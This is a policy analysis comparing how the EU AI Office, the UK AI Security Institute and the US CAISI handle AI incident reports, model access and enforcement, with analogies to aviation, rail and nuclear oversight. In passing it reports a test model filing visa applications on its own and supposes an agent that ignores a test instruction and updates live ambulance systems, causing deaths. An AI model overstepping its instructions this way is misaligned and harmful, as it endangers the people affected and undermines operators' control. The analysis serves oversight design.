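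On 29 September, Trump signed a second order and an accord with AI companies. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The accord is not legally binding, though Trump has called it "morally binding".

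On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and the others in August. The department processed none of them. The next day the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump had just set up, announced that AI companies must disclose and fix security incidents involving their models. The task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

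The announcement named no penalty or means of enforcement, but *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes it as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. The Force's leaders also said they would not tolerate "delayed notification" but did not say how many days counted as a delay.

This reporting system belongs to officials outside CAISI's own department, though CAISI may still help to analyse the reports. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names the Force's heads as the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the Force's vice chairs, is to build the system, which should give the government early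 warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). It also reports that the Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the Force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability". According to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026), the Force discussed in November having critical sectors report AI-powered cyberattacks, even though the US law that underpins cyber information sharing was due to expire in December. The victims of an attack would make these reports, and they may notice it before the developer does.

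Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the September accord, according to Stan, so CAISI does not lead the follow-up to it either.

The US government has strong powers over AI companies, but it uses them through bodies other than CAISI. Over the summer, it banned exports of an earlier generation of Anthropic's Mythos model after the Commerce Department raised concerns about its safeguards. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes the administration dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that knows this may find even a non-binding request from CAISI hard to refuse. But export controls only determine who can use a model, and they provide no information about what has gone wrong with it.

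Some states already require reports by law. Critical safety incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services under California's SB 53, and to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services under New York's RAISE Act. Illinois has also passed a reporting law.

### The three bodies compared

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report incidents to it | Yes, for providers of models with systemic risk | None | None; the White House's demand runs through a separate task force |
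| Power to demand information | Yes | None | None |
| Access to models | Can require it on two legal grounds | Voluntary, often before release | By agreement with at least five companies, before release |
| Power to order changes | Yes, through the Commission | None | None |
| Penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None | None |
| Evaluation capacity | 36 people in the unit for the most advanced models (July 2026), plus contractors | More than 100 technical staff; £66 million a year | Up to $10 million for 2026 |

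The figures in the last row are not directly comparable, because the AI Office's unit also prepares legal cases and the UK institute spends part of its budget on research and grants. Even so, the UK institute clearly has more capacity to test models than either of the other two bodies.

### One incident in three capitals

Suppose an American company sells an AI agent that a software contractor uses to maintain ambulance dispatch systems in London, Washington and Brussels. One night in February 2027, the contractor tells the agent to test an update on a copy of the system. The agent installs the update on the live systems instead. Dispatchers lose their screens for two hours, and a patient dies in each city while waiting for an ambulance. On Monday 1 March, the company learns from its logs that its model ignored the instruction.

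In London, the developer does not have to tell the AI Security Institute anything. The institute could call the developer, test the public version of the model as any customer can, and try to recreate the failure in simulation. If it had tested the model before release, it could also check its old results for warning signs. It could not force the developer to hand over its logs. The ambulance service might have to notify other British regulators under cybersecurity or data protection law, but those duties would not apply to the developer.

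In Washington, CAISI could ask the company for information under their agreement, if they have one, but could not require it. The Super Intelligence Force would expect a prompt report, and a company that stayed silent would risk angering the administration without knowing what penalty to expect. The FTC can demand documents in consumer protection cases, which might give the government the facts, but such a case would be about unfair or deceptive business practices rather than the incident itself.

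State law could be more useful here. California's SB 53 covers deaths that result from a developer losing control of its model, and normally gives developers 15 days to report them. If the company is large enough to be covered, it would probably have to inform the Office of Emergency Services by 16 March. The company might argue that an agent that installs software in the wrong place is faulty but not out of control.

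If the model carries systemic risk and the company has signed the Code of Practice, its first report must reach the AI Office by 11 March, ten days after it learned of the model's role in a death. The AI Office could then demand the logs and the internal messages from that week. If the answers were inadequate, it could test the model after consulting the Member States. If the tests raised serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission could order the company to change the model. A company that hid the incident or refused to cooperate could face a fine.

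The London and Washington deaths would probably appear in the Brussels report too, since they had the same cause. If the agent had failed only in London, it would be less clear whether the company had to report the death to the AI Office. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not say where the harm must happen, but the company could argue that a death in Britain does not concern an EU regulator. The AI Office's right to a report would then be disputed, and the British institute would have no right to one.

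### Early access and the right to insist

The voluntary system has done better at getting models early. Jones's statement that Anthropic had never before bypassed the UK institute implies that British testers examined the original Mythos before its limited release. The AI Office spent months negotiating over that model. The Act also gives the AI Office little claim to a model before it is on the market, when testing is most useful to the developer.

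Company staff may also speak more freely to testers who cannot fine them, particularly about weaknesses they have not yet fixed. It is uncertain how far this explains the UK institute's access, because the institute also offers skilled testers, a government's knowledge of national security threats and a useful endorsement. Companies might value these just as much if the institute had legal powers.

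The events of September show how easily voluntary access can be withdrawn. Anthropic could withhold a model from the UK institute without giving a reason that any court would examine, and the White House could ask another company to do the same. The AI Office would have been in a stronger position, but perhaps only slightly in this case. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations, so it could have argued that the model was not on the EU market, unless the Commission could treat it as a version of a model that was.

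A US export ban would be a harder problem for the Commission. If the US government forbade Anthropic from giving a model to foreigners and the Commission legally demanded access to it, the company would almost certainly obey its own government. The Commission's power to fine would then be useful mainly as a bargaining tool, because few companies would want to lose the European market over a test.

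The case for legal powers is stronger for incidents than for testing before release. A developer preparing a launch often benefits from a second opinion on its model. After an accident, the same developer may face lawsuits, bad publicity and a falling share price, and has good reason to say as little as possible. Voluntary disclosure worked in some cases in 2026, including Anthropic's, but outsiders exposed the wiki and RubyGems incidents, which neither institute could have required OpenAI to report.

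The AI Office could use the UK institute's findings. The 2023 policy paper foresaw sharing test results with other countries where companies would release the models, if this could be done safely. If the institute found the same fault in several companies' models, the AI Office would have a good reason to open its own evaluation and use its legal powers to obtain the versions and logs that the institute could not. Companies might then become more careful about what they show the British testers.

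## The case for and against combining the three roles

In the EU, incident reports go to the same office that tests models and enforces the law, unlike in the UK and the US. This makes each report more useful, but companies may send fewer reports, or less frank ones, to an office that can fine them.

### What one body can do with a report

A provider might report that its agent deleted a hospital's records because the hospital had set it up in an unusual way. The AI Office could test the agent in that setup and in ordinary ones. If the agent deletes records in the ordinary setups too, the provider's explanation is wrong and the Office knows what to ask next. A body that only collected reports would have to trust the explanation or pass the file to a separate testing body, which would need its own access to the model.

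The Office can also require a company to supply information it has left out. It did this in October, when it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after they had volunteered documents, whereas the UK institute could only have asked the companies again to provide the information voluntarily.

A more practical argument for combining the roles is that few people can judge a company's root cause analysis of an advanced model, and most of them could also test the model. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, in a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties. That is too few to keep a separate reporting body busy. The statement also describes how the UK institute used its own head-hunters, trips to California and unusually high pay to recruit from the leading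 AI companies. The EU would find it harder to do this for two or three bodies at once, and the AI Office's evaluation unit is already small.

Reporting to an enforcer can also deter carelessness. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim's comparison of incident reporting in nine US industries, cites research on states that require companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because the duty discouraged unsafe practices. But some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

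These figures count complaints, so they measure safety only indirectly, and the theft of a credit card number is very different from the escape of an AI agent. But they show that a duty to report to an enforcer can change what companies do.

### What companies may hold back

The main argument against the combination is that people report less when a report can be used against them. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits. The survey measured what individuals said they would do, and a company with a legal duty to report and a compliance department may behave differently. Wei and Heim also note that firms may write fewer incident documents if they fear the documents will surface in court. An AI company could meet every reporting deadline and still tell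 its engineers to discuss the causes by phone to avoid creating written records.

Evaluators could also lose candour from companies. Mätzler, who represents providers before the AI Office, describes its approach up to August 2026 as "very cooperative". An engineer could mention a half-understood weakness to an official without much risk. Now the same remark might lead to an information request, so the company has a reason to send a lawyer to the meeting. Model access has also become a subject of legal argument. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, called for "significant improvements" to the Commission's draft rules on evaluations and fines in its response, *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026).

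Enforcement could also crowd out learning from incidents. Learning requires officials to look for patterns across companies, including in incidents where nobody broke a rule, but officials preparing a case look for evidence of a breach. When staff are short, cases with court deadlines take priority. The Code's chairs saw signs of this in 2025, before the Office had any cases to bring. They wrote that the Office's staff constantly had to meet urgent deadlines and that it was nobody's job to follow the frontier of AI development. They recommended a separate foresight unit and 100 people in the safety unit, almost three times as many as the evaluation unit had a year later.

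A regulator may prefer not to hear about incidents. Wei and Heim point out that reports can damage the reputation of the agency that was supposed to prevent the harm. If the AI Office has read a provider's safety documents for a model without objecting, a disaster involving that model would also reflect badly on the Office.

The threat of fines can also lead companies to report too much. BSA (2025), the trade association of the business software industry, warned that a system requiring an alert "every time an AI model hiccups" would become noisy and worse at spotting serious incidents. BSA has an interest in lighter duties and was responding to the consultation on high-risk systems, but its point also holds for models, because a company that cannot tell what counts as serious may report everything to be safe.

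### When it pays to report

These arguments pull in different directions, and a simple inequality helps to show which of them matters most. A company that thinks only about money will report an incident when

C < p × S

C is the expected cost of reporting, p is the chance that the AI Office finds out about an unreported incident, and S is the penalty for silence, which includes everything the company loses if the Office finds out.

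All figures in this example are invented. Suppose reporting would cost a company €40 million: €25 million in expected fines and ordered changes for the safety failure behind the incident, €10 million in lawsuits and bad publicity, and €5 million in lawyers and staff time. If the company stays silent and the Office finds out, it pays the same €40 million plus €110 million for the concealment, so S is €150 million. If the chance of discovery is 20%, silence has an expected cost of €30 million, which is less than the €40 million cost of reporting, so the company doesn't report.

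The safeguards in the table apply only to companies that report, so they lower C and leave S alone.

| Change (all figures invented) | C | p × S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | €40m | 20% × €150m = €30m | Silence |
| Reporting is no admission of wrongdoing, which saves €2m in lawsuits | €38m | €30m | Silence |
| Confidentiality, which halves the cost of lawsuits and publicity | €35m | €30m | Silence |
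| Both of these together | €33m | €30m | Silence |
| Credit for cooperation, which halves the expected fines and ordered changes | €27.5m | €30m | Report |
| A ban on using the report as evidence, which cuts them to €10m | €25m | €30m | Report |
| Better detection | €40m | 30% × €150m = €45m | Report |
| A higher penalty for concealment | €40m | 20% × €210m = €42m | Report |
| Reports go to a separate body with no fines and no legal duty | €15m | 20% × €40m = €8m | Silence |

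In the last row, moving the reports to a body without enforcement powers removes the €25 million, but if it also removes the duty to report, it removes the €110 million for concealment as well. Reporting still costs €15 million in lawsuits, publicity and staff time, while silence costs only €8 million. Separation therefore does not produce reports by itself, and a voluntary system also has to offer the reporter something.

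The result in this example depends heavily on p, the chance of discovery. With a victim as visible as Hugging Face, p might be 90%, the expected cost of silence would be €135 million, and no safeguard would be necessary. In 2026, according to Euractiv, OpenAI apparently reported the Hugging Face breach but filed no formal report on RubyGems. This fits the example but does not prove that OpenAI made such a calculation, since it may simply have thought that RubyGems was not a serious incident.

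Doubt about the law weakens the duty to report in the same way. If the company thinks a court is only 50% likely to agree that it had to report, the expected penalty for concealment drops to €55 million, S to €95 million, and the cost of silence to €19 million. Credit for cooperation would then no longer be enough to make reporting cheaper than silence. A clearer definition of a serious incident could therefore encourage reporting as much as a larger fine would.

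The inequality simplifies how real companies decide. Nobody knows p, an employee may report through the whistleblower tool, and many managers would obey the law even if it lost the company money. The inequality is still a fair guide to which way a company is under pressure to decide when its lawyers and engineers disagree about whether to file.

### What the 2025 design paper recommends

Wei and Heim conclude that one reporting system can in theory serve both learning and accountability, but that this is rare in practice because the two goals call for opposite designs. Companies will voluntarily report few of their own failures if the reports go straight to a regulator that can fine them. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that governments may need several systems, each with one goal, such as a confidential channel for industry and a separate one through which citizens can trigger audits.

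They describe mandatory reporting to a regulator as the normal arrangement for severe harm and do not argue against it. They suggest that a phased duty, with a quick first report and details later, may suit serious AI incidents. For near misses they favour voluntary, non-punitive channels, because a system that collects only reports of disasters misses most of what there is to learn. In one hospital study, less than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none.

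Wei and Heim draw on nine US case studies: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. These are good evidence of how established industries organize incident reporting, but weaker evidence of what works, because the industries differ in many other respects. Wei and Heim chose industries with well-developed reporting, did not weigh costs against benefits, and left out security incidents, in which outsiders attack the AI. They also warn that some lessons may not transfer outside the US.

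Applied to the EU, their argument supports the duty in Article 55, under which the AI Office receives mandatory reports of severe harm, as regulators usually do. It also gives a reason to criticise the EU for having no separate, protected channel for near misses with AI models.

### Aviation: three bodies

US aviation divides the work among three bodies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines and pilots and can punish both. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes but has no regulatory authority. NASA, which does not regulate airlines either, collects confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others through its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

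According to Wei and Heim, the ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has produced information that no other source provided. NASA removes the names, and the FAA cannot use the reports for enforcement, with certain exceptions. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can also normally avoid a penalty, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. In terms of the inequality, reporting has almost no downside for the pilot and lowers the expected penalty for a violation.

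The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) does not protect reports of accidents or crimes, and aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents immediately. An AI incident that causes a death, which the EU AI Act defines as serious, is the equivalent of an accident. The ASRS is therefore a model for handling the near misses that the Act leaves out, but not a reason to take serious incidents away from the AI Office.

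It would also be hard to copy. Removing names protects identities when thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft, but with perhaps 5 to 15 AI providers, a one-sentence description of what a model did could identify its developer. Wei and Heim add that competition makes AI companies reluctant to share information, and that some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes depend on labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

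The NTSB is the better model for what happens after a disaster. Airlines and manufacturers take part in its investigations, and Wei and Heim think access to the findings makes them more willing to do so. US law also keeps the Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash out of damages suits. The Board explains the crash, and the FAA decides separately whether to punish anyone. The EU has no such investigator for AI, so after a serious incident the AI Office would have to find the cause and build any enforcement case with the same few people.

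Regulators can get good reporting too. One study estimated that the FAA's own systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, and at least ten other systems contributed reports. But these collisions are rarely anyone's fault, so an airline loses little by reporting them. An AI company has much more to lose by reporting how its model got around a safeguard.

### Rail and nuclear power

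The US railway regulator tried to copy the ASRS, again with NASA running the system. By 2022, only 23 of about 800 railroad companies had joined, and some later left because they did not think it worked. Having an independent body receive the reports was not enough to get most companies to join, as we would expect from the last row of the invented table. A confidential channel for AI near misses could fail in the same way if companies gained nothing by joining.

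US nuclear regulation is the closest parallel to the EU's arrangement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission receives mandatory reports from power plants, inspects the plants, and can fine their operators or order a shutdown. Operators must report emergencies within an hour and many lesser events within 60 days. They have continued to report even though one body plays all three roles.

This is possible because the regulator has several things the AI Office lacks. It keeps inspectors at the plants, so an operator that hides an event is likely to be caught. Its enforcement policy gives credit to operators that find their own violations and correct them promptly. Its rules list reportable events in technical detail, whereas the AI Act lists four broad harms. The Hungarian idea of placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies would come closest to resident inspectors, but it is still only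 a proposal.

Nuclear operators can also discuss safety problems outside the regulator. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US industry founded its own institute, where operators review one another's plants and share lessons in confidence. Wei and Heim also describe three separate reporting systems run by the International Atomic Energy Agency, for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. Nuclear power therefore shows that a regulator with all three roles can obtain reports, but the industry also learns through other channels.

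Evidence on reporting rates is thin in all these fields because unreported incidents are hard to count. For example, about 90% of the reports in the US medicines regulator's main database come from device manufacturers with a legal duty to report. This shows that a duty produces reports, but not what share of device failures are reported.

### How well the EU's safeguards work

Under recital 10 of the Code's safety chapter, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and according to act legal, the Commission takes the same position. The Commission should therefore not treat the filing itself as proof of a breach, but it can still act on the facts in the report, such as a provider's statement that it switched off a safeguard to save money.

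The statement is also weak because it appears in a recital of a voluntary code. The recital does not bind a court, and companies that have not signed the Code cannot easily rely on it. The binding text of the NIS2 Directive includes a similar promise that notifying an incident must not in itself expose the organisation to increased liability, but the AI Act has no equivalent for model providers.

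Confidentiality is a stronger protection, but mainly against outsiders. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information, to request only strictly necessary data, and to delete it when no longer needed. The Code confirms that this covers information signatories send to the AI Office. A provider can therefore describe a weakness without expecting a competitor to read about it.

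Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 protects companies too well, because regulators face a high and undefined threshold while a company can often obstruct access merely by asserting that something is a secret. This is a fair criticism of the Act on its own, but the 2026 regulation on evaluations and fines partly addresses it, at least once formal proceedings are open. The European Commission can then require a company to justify its claim for each document or part of a document, and may treat the information as not confidential if the company fails to. It can also disclose a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest, after giving the company at least a week to object.

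Article 78 does little to keep a report out of a lawsuit. It binds the Commission and others who apply the Act, but not an American judge who orders a company to produce its own copy. Bot Mutiny's blog post *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) already mentions a lawsuit connected with the Hugging Face breach. Article 78 also leaves intact duties to give information under national criminal law, which could matter after a death.

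Confidentiality also makes it harder to learn from incidents, because other developers cannot avoid a fault they never hear about. Article 78 preserves the authorities' ability to issue warnings and allows the Commission to share confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU under suitable agreements. But the UK institute says it is not a regulator, so the AI Office might need the company's agreement to show an incident report to the foreign body best placed to investigate it.

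Credit for cooperation is the weakest safeguard in the text of the Act, but it is the one that changes the company's decision in the invented example. The factors that Article 101 lists for setting a fine do not include whether the company reported the problem itself. Article 99, which governs fines for other breaches of the Act, lists both cooperation with the authorities and whether the company notified the infringement. A model provider could argue that proportionality requires the same credit under Article 101, but the Commission could reply that lawmakers included it in Article 99 and left it out of Article 101.

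The Commission could encourage reporting without new legislation. In cartel cases it publishes its leniency terms in advance, and the first company to confess can avoid the fine entirely. It could publish a similar notice for AI incidents, offering a fixed reduction in fines for a prompt and complete report.

A full waiver would go too far because it would weaken the reason to prevent incidents. In the invented example, an incident would cost a company that reports it €15 million instead of €40 million. Halving the expected fines is enough to make reporting worthwhile and keeps most of the deterrent.

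### Using a company's own report against it

Nothing in the AI Act prevents the European Commission from using a serious incident report as evidence against the company that wrote it. Article 78 restricts disclosure but not enforcement, and it expressly allows authorities to request data to exercise their powers. The confidentiality rules for the case file also let the Commission use whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

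General EU law limits what the Commission can compel a company to say. In *Orkem*, a 1989 competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may require a company to supply facts and existing documents, even if they help to prove a breach, but may not force it to give answers that amount to admitting one. Article 91 of the AI Act, on information requests, does not include this rule, but the courts would very probably apply it anyway, because it rests on the rights of defence, which apply whenever the Commission can impose a fine.

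The rule against self-incrimination would help a provider only a little. In an information request, the Office could not demand an answer to the question "Did you fail to reduce this risk, in breach of Article 55?" It could demand the logs, the test results and the date on which the safety team first saw them, and those would usually be enough to show a breach. An incident report consists mostly of such facts. The root cause analysis comes closest to a confession because it covers any failures of safeguards, but a company can describe a failure without conceding that it was unlawful. Signatories have also voluntarily agreed to provide that analysis, which makes it harder to argue that they were compelled.

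Other laws give more protection to those who report. German data protection law forbids the authorities from using a company's notification of a data breach in proceedings to fine it, unless the company consents. EU aviation law bars Member States from bringing proceedings over inadvertent breaches they learn of only through a report, although it excludes wilful misconduct and leaves national criminal law intact. Either rule could be adapted for AI models. The Commission could still prove its case from logs, tests and witnesses, and the AI Office's testing powers would make that easier than it is for most regulators.

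If a ban on using reports also covered evidence that the Commission found by following them up, a company could protect itself by putting everything damaging into its first filing. A ban limited to the reports themselves would avoid this. Because it would restrict powers that the Act gives the Commission, the safest way to introduce it would be to amend the Act. A notice on credit for cooperation could take effect much sooner, though.
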